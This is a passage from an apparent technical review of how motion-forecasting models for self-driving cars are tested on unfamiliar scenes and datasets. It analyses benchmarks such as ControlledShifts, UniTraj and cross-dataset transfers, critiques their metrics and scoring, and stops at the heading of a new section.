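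They chose which contexts to withhold by *Kalman difficulty*, the error of a simple extrapolation of recent motion two, four and six seconds ahead. For the open-world test, they repeatedly withheld the hardest ego context and the hardest social context until the test set was large enough. For the closed-world test, they followed the same procedure but put half the combinations involving each withheld context back into training.

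Both test sets were about 20% harder than their validation sets by Kalman difficulty. The errors of a small MTR model with 2.5 million parameters rose by 5.0% in the closed-world test and 14.7% in the open-world test. These figures are averages over minADE, minFDE and BrierFDE, with each difficulty class weighted equally so that the many easy cases don't dominate. Since difficulty rose about equally in both tests, the larger increase in the open-world test probably comes from contexts that were entirely new to the model.

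The split assigns individual agents, rather than whole scenes, to training or test. Two agents from the same junction can therefore end up in different sets, and a test agent may have appeared in training as another agent's neighbour. If so, the model had some exposure to the scene, and the true gaps may be larger than those measured.

*LongComp* also adds two components to MTR, one that combines small modules according to the two contexts and one that learns to predict Kalman difficulty. The paper reports that together they cut the gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%, but it measures both gaps against the *unmodified* MTR's error on familiar contexts. The table compares that error with the modified model's own error, as minFDE in metres.

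| Test | Model | Familiar contexts | Withheld contexts | Gap from original MTR | Gap from own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | MTR | 4.63 | 4.99 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Closed-world | Modified MTR | 4.41 | 4.84 | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| Open-world | MTR | 4.33 | 5.15 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Open-world | Modified MTR | 4.28 | 5.01 | 15.6% | 17.1% |

The modified model is better on every result in the table, which is a good reason to prefer it. In the closed-world test, however, it improved more on familiar contexts than on withheld ones, so the gap between them grew.

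### Withholding road shapes

The clusters in the SafeShift comparison follow a method by Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*. They described each of 245,414 records from Argoverse, another driving dataset, with 21 features, such as the angle by which the lane bends. They then compressed these features to two dimensions, grouped the records into ten clusters, used seven for training and validation, and withheld three.

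Ye and colleagues group the records with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, so clusters in two dimensions can never overlap. Their plots would therefore show separate clusters whether or not the split works, though they cite this separation as evidence that it does. The records may still overlap in the features that the compression discarded. Running models on the split gives better evidence. The table gives minADE in metres for three-second forecasts, first for each model as published and then with a change of coordinates called Frenét+.

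| Model | Familiar clusters | Withheld clusters | Familiar, with Frenét+ | Withheld, with Frenét+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 0.634 | 1.969 | 0.828 | 0.998 |
| LSTM with map | 2.087 | 2.262 | 2.092 | 2.106 |
| WIMP | 0.751 | 0.831 | 0.760 | 0.772 |
| LaneGCN | 0.715 | 0.765 | 0.722 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | 0.764 | 0.860 | 0.776 | 0.788 |

The nearest-neighbour model forecasts by looking up similar tracks in the training data. It has the lowest minADE of the five models on familiar clusters, but its error triples on withheld ones. The neural networks' error rises by 7% to 12%.

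*Frenét coordinates* give a car's position as the distance travelled along a lane's centreline and the offset to one side. A car that keeps to the middle of a bend has the same coordinates as a car on a straight road, so the model doesn't have to learn every curve separately. Frenét+ picks the centreline that best matches the car's recent path in position and shape, and converts the model's input to coordinates along it. With Frenét+, HiVT's error fell by 8% on withheld clusters but rose by 1.5% on familiar ones.

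This remedy depends on agents following lanes. On SafeShift's safety split, which includes pedestrians and cyclists, Frenét+ lowered MTR's test collision rate only from 0.100 to 0.099 and raised A-VRNN's from 0.099 to 0.103. The cluster split itself also had little effect on WOMD, raising MTR's average error from 0.69 m to 0.71 m. A model that passes a test on withheld road shapes may therefore still fail when other people's behavior changes.

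### Shifts within and beyond the training range

With clusters, we can't easily tell how far a withheld group lies from the training data. It may fall between two training clusters or well outside all of them. A simulator removes this uncertainty because it can change one number and keep everything else fixed. *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (2022) introduced a set of simulated crowds in which people walk across a circle and only the *minimum separation distance*, or how close they come to one another, varies. The eight versions run from 0.1 m to 0.8 m in steps of 0.1 m.

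*Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* (Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on crowds with distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 m and tests it on all eight distances. The model must interpolate at 0.2 and 0.4 m, which lie between the training distances, and extrapolate at 0.6 m and above.

GCRL, the model by Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues, separates features that all crowds share from features specific to one kind of crowd. Across five training runs, its average error hardly changed at distances within the training range, such as 0.4 m. Beyond that range, the model needed some further training on the new crowd. With 64 to 384 examples, its average error was 34% lower than that of an earlier method given the same number. The absolute errors look much smaller than errors based on the best of six generated paths because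 the researchers scored the best of 100.

Testing GCRL only at 0.2 and 0.4 m would have suggested that it copes with changes in personal space. Tests on real data can mislead in the same way. SafeShift withholds the top of a scale, so it tests extrapolation. The closed-world test in *LongComp* is closer to interpolation, since each part of the situation is familiar. An evaluator with a numerical score could also withhold a band from the middle of the scale. If the error rose as much there as at the top, extreme values would not be the cause.

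### Three splits of the same 45,000 scenes

ControlledShifts splits one pool of WOMD scenes in three ways, each based on a different description of the scenes. Each split uses 70% of the scenes for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. A fourth, random split called Uniform serves as the comparison.

**BackgroundAgents** uses the human labels from CausalAgents to count the agents in each scene that don't influence the AV. Navarro and colleagues withhold the 15% of scenes with the most such agents and delete those agents from the test scenes. They leave the training scenes as recorded.

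**EgoSafeShift** adapts the SafeShift score to the AV's point of view and withholds the top 15% of scenes. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan et al., 2026) describes the updated scoring code, which can weight agents by how close they come to the AV and gives extra weight to encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. In a sample of 5,000 WOMD scenes, cyclists made up less than 1% of the tracks, so without extra weight they would contribute little to most scores. Unlike the original score, the updated code also caps each feature. Inverse time to collision grows without limit as two agents approach contact, and the cap prevents one such value from deciding a scene's rank.

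**Environments** turns each map into a graph of connected points and summarizes it with NetLSD, which models heat spreading through the graph and records how it disperses over time. Early readings reflect local connections, and later readings reflect the overall layout. Navarro and colleagues grouped the summaries into ten clusters and withheld those with the highest *silhouette scores*, whose members are similar to one another and very different from the rest.

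The withheld roads turned out to be mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings, while the training scenes include large junctions and parking areas. Environments therefore measures how well a model trained on complicated roads handles simple ones. A company expanding from suburbs into a city centre needs the opposite test, which would require withholding the complicated roads.

Navarro and colleagues take the small overlap between the test sets as a sign that the three benchmarks measure separate things. Most pairs overlap by 8% or 9%, calculated as the number of scenes in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random selections of 15% of the scenes would overlap by about 8%, so most pairs overlap about as much as they would by chance.

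BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift overlap by only 1%, so about 2% of the scenes in one test set are also in the other, instead of the expected 15%. The two descriptions are therefore strongly negatively related. This is probably because the safety score divides by the number of agents, which ranks crowded scenes lower. EgoSafeShift may therefore leave out many scenes that are both crowded and dangerous.

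### How the five models did

Navarro and colleagues trained AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), SceneTransformer (7.6 million), and the Wayformer and reduced MTR described earlier. The fifth model, Naive, has 624,000 parameters and receives only the AV's own track. The next table shows the percentage change from validation to test, averaged over the five models.

| Split | minFDE | minADE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
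|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +0.6% | +0.4% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | +23.8% | +26.3% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +13.6% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | +12.7% | +8.5% | −5.4% |

Of the three shifted splits, BackgroundAgents has the largest rise in displacement error but also the largest fall in collisions. EgoSafeShift has the smallest rise in minFDE, yet it is the only one in which collisions became more common. A single benchmark and a single metric are therefore not enough to judge which shift is worst.

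The averages also conceal large differences between models, as the changes in minFDE show.

| Model | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |

On Environments, performance dropped about half as much for Wayformer and MTR as for SceneTransformer, and less than a quarter as much as for AutoBot. AutoBot's results should be read with care, because its errors follow an unusual pattern. For the other models, the error at the final step is generally two and a half to three times the average error along the path, as expected when mistakes accumulate. AutoBot's two errors are almost equal, and on EgoSafeShift its minADE is larger than its minFDE. Its paths seem to go wrong in the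 middle and come back at the end, which suggests a problem in training or scoring.

The BackgroundAgents test scenes differ from the training scenes in two ways: they were unusually crowded to begin with, and all their background agents were then deleted. Naive never receives information about other agents, so the deletion can't affect its forecasts, and its 12.3% rise in minFDE must come from the choice of scenes. The other four models' errors rose by 21% to 27%, and a substantial part of that rise may have the same source. We can't isolate the effect of deletion by subtracting 12.3%, because different scenes may be difficult for a model with a map. But the 21.1% average doesn't measure how much deleting irrelevant agents harms a forecast.

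Naive's collision rate on BackgroundAgents fell by 12% even though its forecasts got worse and the deletion left its input unchanged. This fits the earlier warning that a lower collision rate after a deletion doesn't show that forecasts are safer.

On Environments, Naive's minFDE fell by 4.6%, so the withheld roads were, if anything, easier to predict from the AV's motion alone. All four models with maps got worse there. This is fairly good evidence that the unfamiliar layout increased their errors, because harder scenes should have increased Naive's too. Speed could still explain some of the increase, since errors in metres tend to grow with speed, and this may affect models more if they were accurate to begin with.

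### Calculating a quality score

ControlledShifts condenses these results into two scores per model. Both divide a reference error by the model's error, so a ratio above 1 means that the model beats the reference. For each metric, the score multiplies the SEEN and UNSEEN ratios and takes the square root. It then averages the results over the five metrics:

score = (1/5) Σₘ √(SEEN ratio × UNSEEN ratio).

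For *quality*, the reference is Naive on the same split. The calculation for Wayformer on EgoSafeShift is as follows.

| Metric | SEEN ratio | UNSEEN ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrierFDE | 11.480 / 2.592 = 4.43 | 11.810 / 2.847 = 4.15 | 4.29 |
| minFDE | 10.961 / 2.113 = 5.19 | 11.294 / 2.356 = 4.79 | 4.99 |
| minADE | 3.672 / 0.828 = 4.43 | 3.965 / 0.904 = 4.39 | 4.41 |
| Miss rate | 0.643 / 0.374 = 1.72 | 0.687 / 0.378 = 1.82 | 1.77 |
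| Collision rate | 0.049 / 0.052 = 0.94 | 0.053 / 0.066 = 0.80 | 0.87 |

The average is 3.26, and Navarro and colleagues report 3.263, the best quality score of any model on any split. Yet Wayformer does worse on collisions than a model that receives no data about other road users. Doubling Wayformer's collision rate in both parts of the data would lower the last ratio to 0.43 but the quality score only to about 3.18, a drop of less than 3%.

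The weighting comes from the choice of metrics. Three of the five measure displacement, and BrierFDE differs little from minFDE when errors are large, so they largely repeat one another. They can also grow much more than the collision ratio because Naive's displacement errors are so large. A score meant to support a safety decision should show collisions separately. Navarro and colleagues note that SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR do worse than Naive on collisions, while AutoBot does better than every other model.

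### Why the naive model is the most stable

*Stability* compares a model's result on a shifted split with its result on the random Uniform split. A score of 1 means that the model did equally well on both. The table averages each model's scores over the three shifted splits, and the last column leaves Environments out of the average.

| Model | Quality | Stability | Stability without Environments |
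|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.946 | 0.975 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.843 | 0.806 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.971 | 0.966 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.034 | 0.954 |

The least accurate model, Naive, is also the most stable. Like the blind model discussed earlier, it isn't affected by changes in information it doesn't use, and with a final error of more than 10 m it has little accuracy to lose. Navarro and colleagues introduced the quality score for this reason.

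But Naive's first place depends on Environments, where its stability is 1.194. Without that split, it drops to fourth. The score is high because Naive's minFDE was about 10.6 m on both parts of Uniform but 8.0 m and 7.7 m on the two parts of Environments. This is odd because both splits divide the same pool, and moving scenes between parts shouldn't make both parts easier at once.

A simple check is to estimate each model's error over the whole pool by weighting its SEEN error by 0.85 and its UNSEEN error by 0.15, each part's share of the scenes. The table gives this rough average for minFDE, in metres.

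| Model | Uniform | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.58 | 11.57 | 11.01 | 7.99 |
| AutoBot | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.85 | 2.67 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.28 | 4.58 | 3.88 | 3.98 |
| Wayformer | 2.31 | 2.50 | 2.15 | 2.75 |
| MTR | 3.32 | 3.34 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

If only the split had changed, each row should be nearly constant, with slightly higher errors on the shifted splits because the model didn't see some kinds of scene in training. MTR comes close to this pattern. Naive's error is 25% lower on Environments than on Uniform, while Wayformer's is 19% higher. SceneTransformer's and Wayformer's errors were also 7% to 9% lower on EgoSafeShift than on Uniform, although they had trained without the most dangerous scenes.

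Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per benchmark and attribute all the differences to the shift. With a single run, random variation in training and unreported differences in how the scenes were prepared are equally plausible causes of changes this large. This problem especially affects stability, which compares two separately trained copies of a model. The gap between SEEN and UNSEEN errors is more reliable because both come from one copy. Among the four models other than AutoBot, stability scores range only from 0.946 to 1.034, so retraining could easily change their order.

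A model's Stability score can also rise because the validation scenes are easier. Wayformer scored 1.033 on EgoSafeShift even though its minFDE was 11.5% higher on the withheld scenes than on the familiar ones. Removing the most dangerous scenes had lowered its validation error from 2.306 m to 2.113 m, and the square root allowed this drop to offset the higher error on the withheld scenes. Its minFDE on those scenes was 2.356 m, only 1% above its 2.327 m on the Uniform test set.

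### Separating harder scenes from unfamiliar ones

All these gaps compare errors on two different sets of scenes. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, explains why this can mislead. If the test scenes are inherently harder, a model will do worse on them even after training on plenty of similar scenes. To isolate the effect of the shift, an evaluator should keep the test scenes fixed and change the training data.

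*WILDS* describes two ways to check whether a model does badly on the test scenes because they are unfamiliar or because they are hard. Both train a second model for comparison. The cleaner method trains it only on scenes like those in the test, but needs as many of them as there are scenes in the original training set. The more practical method, called *mixed-to-test*, replaces part of the ordinary training data with such scenes and evaluates on the rest of them. Unfamiliarity was the problem if the second model does much better than the first, whereas the scenes are hard if both do equally badly.

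ControlledShifts already has most of what this comparison needs. The Uniform models were trained on a random 70% of the pool, which includes many crowded scenes, dangerous scenes and straight corridors. About 1,000 of the scenes withheld by each benchmark are also in the Uniform test set, so neither the Uniform version of a model nor the version trained on that benchmark has trained on them. Testing both versions on those scenes would show how much of the error comes from leaving that kind of scene out of training, without any new training.

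For BackgroundAgents, the evaluator could test both versions of a model with the background agents present and again with them deleted. Comparing the two versions would measure the effect of not having trained on crowded scenes, while the change in each version's results after the deletion would show the effect of removing the agents. The evaluator would still need to repeat the training several times to rule out luck. With five models and four splits, training each combination five times would take 100 training runs instead of 20.

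## Testing a model on a dataset it was not trained on

All the ControlledShifts scenes come from one company's cars and software, so its splits can't test how a model handles another fleet's recordings. To measure this with a cross-dataset test, the evaluator trains a model on one dataset, converts a second dataset to the same format, and runs the model on it without retraining. Researchers call this "zero-shot" testing. Much of the work is making sure that format differences aren't mistaken for model errors, and choosing what to compare the result with.

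### Making two datasets comparable

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, tested models across WOMD and Argoverse 2, a dataset of 250,000 scenes. Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, also used nuScenes and published software that converts all three datasets to one format. The table lists choices that an evaluator has to make before training.

| Setting | Argoverse 2 | WOMD | Yao and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
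|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 s | 1.1 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Forecast | 6 s | 8 s | 4.1 s | 6 s |
| Steps per second | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Map | lanes with boundaries | no boundaries inside junctions | lane segments and crosswalks | lanes, road lines, crosswalks, speed bumps, stop signs |
| Agents to predict | one | up to eight | one, never the AV | vehicles only |

Features that only one dataset supplies must be removed. Yao and colleagues dropped lane boundaries, and Feng and colleagues dropped the size of each agent's box, which nuScenes lacks. Removing such features probably reduces accuracy very little. *Beyond Features* (2025) added extra map and agent features to a model trained on recordings from Germany and the US and found no measurable improvement. Feng and colleagues also spaced all map points 0.5 m apart, but interpolation can't restore detail missing from a coarser map.

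Other differences remain after the conversion. WOMD and Argoverse 2 both consist of moments selected from recordings for their difficulty, but the selection criteria differ, so the agents to predict differ in kind as well as number. Yao and colleagues had earlier measured more noise in the Argoverse 2 tracks. A model trained on smooth tracks might mistake jitter for the start of a turn, and the resulting error would look like a failure to handle unfamiliar traffic.

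### Two ways to calculate the drop

Feng and colleagues trained MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. The table gives BrierFDE (lower is better) for two of the models. "A2" is Argoverse 2.

| Trained on | Training paths | MTR on nuScenes | MTR on A2 | MTR on WOMD | AutoBot on nuScenes | AutoBot on A2 | AutoBot on WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
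| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 | 3.36 | 4.48 | 6.89 |
| A2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 | 4.35 | 2.51 | 4.43 |
| WOMD | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.47 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 | 3.07 | 2.54 | 2.47 |

Take the models trained on nuScenes and tested on Argoverse 2. One way to calculate the drop is to follow the same trained model from its own dataset to the new one:

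- MTR: (4.50 − 2.86) / 2.86 = 57%
- AutoBot: (4.48 − 3.36) / 3.36 = 33%

The alternative is to keep the test scenes fixed and compare with a copy of the model that trained on Argoverse 2:

- MTR: (4.50 − 2.08) / 2.08 = 116%
- AutoBot: (4.48 − 2.51) / 2.51 = 78%

The two models have nearly the same error on Argoverse 2, 4.48 and 4.50. AutoBot looks more robust both times only because it is less accurate on data like its training data, which makes its drop smaller. The naive model ranked first for stability in ControlledShifts for a similar reason.

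*WILDS* recommends the fixed-test calculation, which removes the effect of one dataset being harder than the other. But the calculation needs a well-trained model for reference. MTR trained on WOMD scored 3.10 on nuScenes, only 8% worse than MTR trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes version is a weak reference because it had just 32,000 training paths. The WOMD version's score is 37% worse than the 2.27 achieved by MTR trained on all three datasets.

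### Controlling for size and place

In all three designs, models trained on WOMD transferred best and those trained on nuScenes worst. Because WOMD also has by far the most data, Feng and colleagues repeated the test for AutoBot with 30,000 random samples from each dataset, and the order stayed the same. On Argoverse 2, for example, AutoBot scored 4.04 after training on WOMD and 4.48 after training on nuScenes. Training on the full WOMD set lowered the first score to 3.23, so dataset size also matters. Feng and colleagues attribute the rest of WOMD's advantage to variety. WOMD has about twice the share of turns, and only 24% of its paths fall in the easiest band for simple extrapolation, compared with 46% in Argoverse 2 and 42% in nuScenes.

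To separate place from sensors and labelling, they trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in a single dataset, nuPlan.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Errors rose in every new city, so format and annotation can't explain the whole gap between datasets. Feng and colleagues point out that Singapore drives on the left, which is consistent with the poor average performance of the model trained there. But the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, so driving side is not the only factor.

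### From intersections to roundabouts

A cross-scenario test comes closer to isolating one change, because it keeps the dataset and changes the type of road. Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, ran one on INTERACTION, which labels its locations by road type. Their model, GNeVA, predicts a probability distribution over where a vehicle may end up, then fills in the path. The table gives minADE in metres.

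| Trained on | Tested at intersections | Tested at roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Roundabouts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Full dataset | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The intersection model seems to transfer better to the new road type. Its error rises by 9%, compared with 27% for the roundabout model. Lu and colleagues give the roundabout model's increase as only 5%, which doesn't match their table.

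Comparing results on the same test scenes reverses the conclusion. The version of the model trained on roundabouts does as well at intersections as the version trained there, but the version trained on intersections does 39% worse at roundabouts than the one trained there. Intersections are harder for this model, so moving to them raises the error even when nothing is lost in the transfer. Training on the full dataset improved both results far more than matching the road type did, though the full dataset also contains more scenes.

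The cross-dataset test of GNeVA adds new sensors and a different selection of traffic.

| Trained on | Tested on Argoverse | Tested on INTERACTION |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| INTERACTION | 0.92 | 0.25 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model loses more accuracy going from INTERACTION to Argoverse than in the other direction, which they expected because Argoverse is more diverse. The losses are nearly equal in metres, 0.14 on Argoverse and 0.12 on INTERACTION, but the order reverses when they are expressed as percentages, 18% on Argoverse and 48% on INTERACTION. Both units are valid, but a claim about which dataset prepares a model better shouldn't depend on a difference of 2 cm.

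### Argoverse 2 and WOMD in both directions

Yao and colleagues compared their own model, EP, with QCNet and Forecast-MAE (FMAE). QCNet has 7.6 million parameters and FMAE has 1.9 million, and both represent input and predicted paths as sequences of points. EP has 345,000 parameters and represents paths as polynomials. A path of 41 points has 82 coordinates, whereas two fifth-degree polynomials, one for each direction, would need only 12 coefficients. A low-degree polynomial can't reproduce jitter, so EP is less able to learn one dataset's noise.

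They also varied *augmentation*, which here means training the model on the futures of agents other than the main agent, on which it is scored. FMAE predicts a single path for each of these other agents, in the main agent's coordinates, and gives their errors less weight. QCNet treats all agents alike, predicting several paths for each in coordinates centred on that agent. EP-F uses FMAE's method, and EP-Q uses QCNet's.

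The next table gives minFDE in metres, for the best of six paths, for models trained on WOMD. The third column is the error on WOMD plus the increase that Yao and colleagues report, and the last column compares the third column with the fourth.

| Model | WOMD-trained, tested on WOMD | WOMD-trained, tested on A2 | A2-trained, tested on A2 | Rise from own dataset | Gap with test fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
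| QCNet | 0.696 | 1.212 | 0.701 | 74% | 73% |
| FMAE | 0.829 | 1.369 | 0.792 | 65% | 73% |
| EP-F | 0.825 | 1.333 | 0.865 | 62% | 54% |
| EP-Q | 0.802 | 1.196 | 0.922 | 49% | 30% |

EP-Q has the smallest rise in error and also the lowest error on Argoverse 2, so the small rise does not just reflect a weak model. But by this measure it beats QCNet by less than 2 cm, and the comparison puts QCNet at a disadvantage, because Yao and colleagues ran out of memory on WOMD's detailed maps and had to limit QCNet to the nearest 50 agents and 80 map elements. EP-Q's lead is clearer by minADE over six paths, at 0.611 m against 0.695 m.

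Polynomials alone helped little, since EP-F improved only slightly on FMAE, which uses the same kind of augmentation. The augmentation in EP-Q helped more, cutting the rise in EP's minADE from 0.310 m to 0.252 m. For QCNet, the same kind of augmentation left the rise at 0.35 m, but the relative rise grew from 88% to 102%, which Yao and colleagues describe as worse robustness. The percentage grew because augmentation reduced the error on WOMD, the baseline for the percentage. QCNet's error on Argoverse 2 also fell, from about 0.74 m to 0.70 m.

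Yao and colleagues expected models trained on WOMD to transfer better than models trained on Argoverse 2, because WOMD had 472,235 training scenes after conversion and Argoverse 2 had 199,908. They found the reverse for EP and QCNet, while FMAE showed no improvement. When EP-Q was trained on WOMD and could make only one prediction, its minADE was 78% higher on Argoverse 2 than on WOMD (1.464 m compared with 0.821 m). When it was trained on Argoverse 2, its minADE was 2% lower on WOMD than on Argoverse 2 (1.139 m compared with 1.161 m).

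EP-Q's near-zero change is another case of a weak model with a small drop. Of the four models trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q had the highest minADE on that dataset. WOMD is also an easier test, and EP-Q's 1.139 m there was 39% worse than the result for EP-Q trained on WOMD. The WOMD-trained version was 26% worse on Argoverse 2 than the version trained there, so by this measure the larger dataset, WOMD, appears to have transferred better, as expected. This result also depends on the reference model, and EP-Q trained on Argoverse 2 is a poor one. Compared with QCNet trained on the test dataset, the gaps are 62% on Argoverse 2 and 39% on WOMD, which reverses the order. The evidence that more data made transfer worse is therefore weak.

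Yao and colleagues suggest two causes for their result. The first is noise: polynomials and augmentation may help a model trained on noisy tracks and tested on clean ones, but not a model trained on clean tracks and tested on noisy ones. Adding noise of a known size to the WOMD tracks would test this. The second is the conversion of WOMD scenes to include five seconds of history, which moved the start of the forecast from 1.1 s to 5 s. WOMD's makers had selected many scenes for a difficult manoeuvre, which may now fall within the history, leaving an easy stretch to predict. Yao and colleagues divided each vehicle's actual displacement by the distance it would have covered at constant speed. The ratios were closer to 1, the value for constant speed and heading, after the later start, which supports this explanation.

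The UniTraj results also fit this. Feng and colleagues found that, with two seconds of history, models trained on WOMD transferred better. With the test set fixed, MTR's gap was 75% from WOMD to Argoverse 2 and 120% in the other direction. History length may therefore partly determine which dataset appears better for training.

### When constant velocity wins

The simplest baseline predicts that each vehicle will continue at its current speed and heading. It needs no training, so its errors can't come from a mismatch between training and test data. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares it with MTR in transfers between WOMD and the original Argoverse. The table gives minADE in metres.

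| Trained on → tested on | MTR trained on the test dataset | MTR without retraining | Constant velocity | Adaptive Prediction Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOMD → Argoverse | 0.41 | 6.85 | 3.27 | 3.05 |
| Argoverse → WOMD | 0.75 | 5.03 | 6.57 | 4.41 |

On Argoverse, constant velocity had less than half the error of MTR trained on WOMD. (The paper's text names the opposite direction, but its table is clear.)

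Adaptive Prediction Ensemble (APE) chooses between the two forecasts with a second network, the routing function, which scores each one and outputs the one with the higher score. This network trains alongside MTR and learns to give the higher score to whichever forecast is closer to the recording. Its training data therefore include MTR's poor early forecasts, which provide examples of failure. APE beat both of its components in both transfers, though on Argoverse it was only 7% better than constant velocity. On familiar data it was slightly worse than MTR alone.

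When tested on Argoverse without training on it, MTR had 17 times the error of a version trained there. Unfamiliar traffic alone seems unlikely to produce a difference this large. In UniTraj, MTR trained on WOMD had less than twice the error on Argoverse 2 of MTR trained on Argoverse 2, and GNeVA reached 0.92 m on the original Argoverse after training only on INTERACTION. The converted input may therefore also have differed from MTR's training input in some way that increased its error. An evaluator can look for such faults by passing scenes from the training dataset through the same conversion and checking that the model's error on them is the same as usual.

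The two rows of the table aren't directly comparable either. Li and colleagues infer from the constant-velocity errors that WOMD has more complicated traffic. But their default forecast is eight seconds, and an Argoverse scene has only three seconds to predict, so part of the difference probably comes from the longer forecast.

*CAMNet* (2025) also used a constant-velocity baseline, on a dataset that has no maps and was built from the position messages that connected vehicles broadcast. It tested models trained on Argoverse 2 before and after fine-tuning them (training them further) on the new dataset. The proposed network beat the baseline after fine-tuning.

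### Whether more datasets close the gap

In UniTraj, training MTR on all three datasets lowered its error by 21% on nuScenes and 4% on Argoverse 2, and left it unchanged on WOMD. The gains on nuScenes were largest for rare manoeuvres. BrierFDE fell from 8.13 to 2.98 for right U-turns but rose slightly for stationary vehicles. AutoBot improved on nuScenes but not on Argoverse 2, perhaps because a model with 1.5 million parameters is too small to make use of that much data.

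These gains don't show that the combined model would do better on a new dataset, because it had trained on data from all three test sources. The same applies to *MAVEN-T* (2026), which reports that joint training on three datasets reduced its worst cross-dataset degradation to 12.3%. *DeepUrban* (2026) adds aerial recordings to nuScenes and shows scenes where training on both gave better vehicle forecasts than training on nuScenes alone. These scenes were selected for their large differences, so they are not a good measure of the average benefit.

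Ullrich, McMaster and Graichen (2024) were more pessimistic about joint training in *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions*. They transferred MTR from WOMD to simulated German roads. The table gives minADE in metres.

| Training | Tested on WOMD | Tested on German roads |
|---|---|---|
| WOMD only | 0.888 | 1.526 |
| German roads only | 4.670 | 2.412 |
| Both together | 0.886 | 1.946 |
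| WOMD, then fine-tuning | 1.926 | 0.651 |
| WOMD, then fine-tuning of the encoder only | 1.882 | 0.831 |

Fine-tuning worked best on the new roads, but it more than doubled the error on WOMD, an effect known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Adjusting only the encoder, the 8% of the network that processes the scene, achieved most of the gain and took less computing time, but it caused almost as much forgetting.

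Ullrich and colleagues conclude that a single model for several settings doesn't yet seem realistic, but their results support this only weakly. The model trained only on German roads did worse there than the one trained without them, although fine-tuning on the same scenes reduced the error to 0.651 m. The German-only model was evidently undertrained, perhaps because limited memory forced the researchers to process one scene at a time instead of 80. Joint training may have had the same problem.

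In a larger study, *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) examined which dataset to train on first. They trained a small version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, for 552 transfers in all. They scored every transfer on three-second forecasts, although they trained the models to predict up to eight seconds ahead where the recordings were long enough.

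They then tried to predict the results from the data. A separate network compressed each agent's motion and surroundings into 32 numbers, and they summarized each dataset by the mean and spread of those numbers. From these summaries they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the test dataset contains situations that are very unlikely in the training dataset. Its value depends on which dataset is used for training. For two bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 3, it is 0.65 if the wide curve is the training data and 2.90 if the narrow one is. Between WOMD and nuScenes, it was 358 when training on WOMD and 36,602 when training on nuScenes, which is consistent with UniTraj's finding that models trained on WOMD transferred better.

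Across all transfers, the rank correlation between KL divergence and minADE was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical order. For the ratio of average speeds alone, it was 0.62. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because about a third of the transfers pair a pedestrian-only dataset with one of the others, and these are easy to recognize as poor matches. The study also correlates divergence with the error itself rather than with the increase in error over a model trained on the test dataset, so some of the correlation may reflect how hard each test dataset is.

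KL divergence was also useful for choosing which dataset to train on first, because models that started on datasets closer to Argoverse generally did better after fine-tuning on it. In 20 further transfers, performance on the original dataset tended to fall more when the new dataset was further from it. The rank correlation was 0.73, with a wide confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.91. Westny and colleagues therefore favor selecting relevant data over pooling all available data. They also note that today's large pretrained "foundation models" are too slow for use in a car.

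None of these experiments tests a large pretrained model on a dataset kept out of its training. Even without one, researchers could check whether varied training data helps in a new place by training the UniTraj models on two of the three datasets and testing them on the third. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the combined training set should be no larger than either dataset alone.

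## Testing whether a model signals that a scene is unfamiliar

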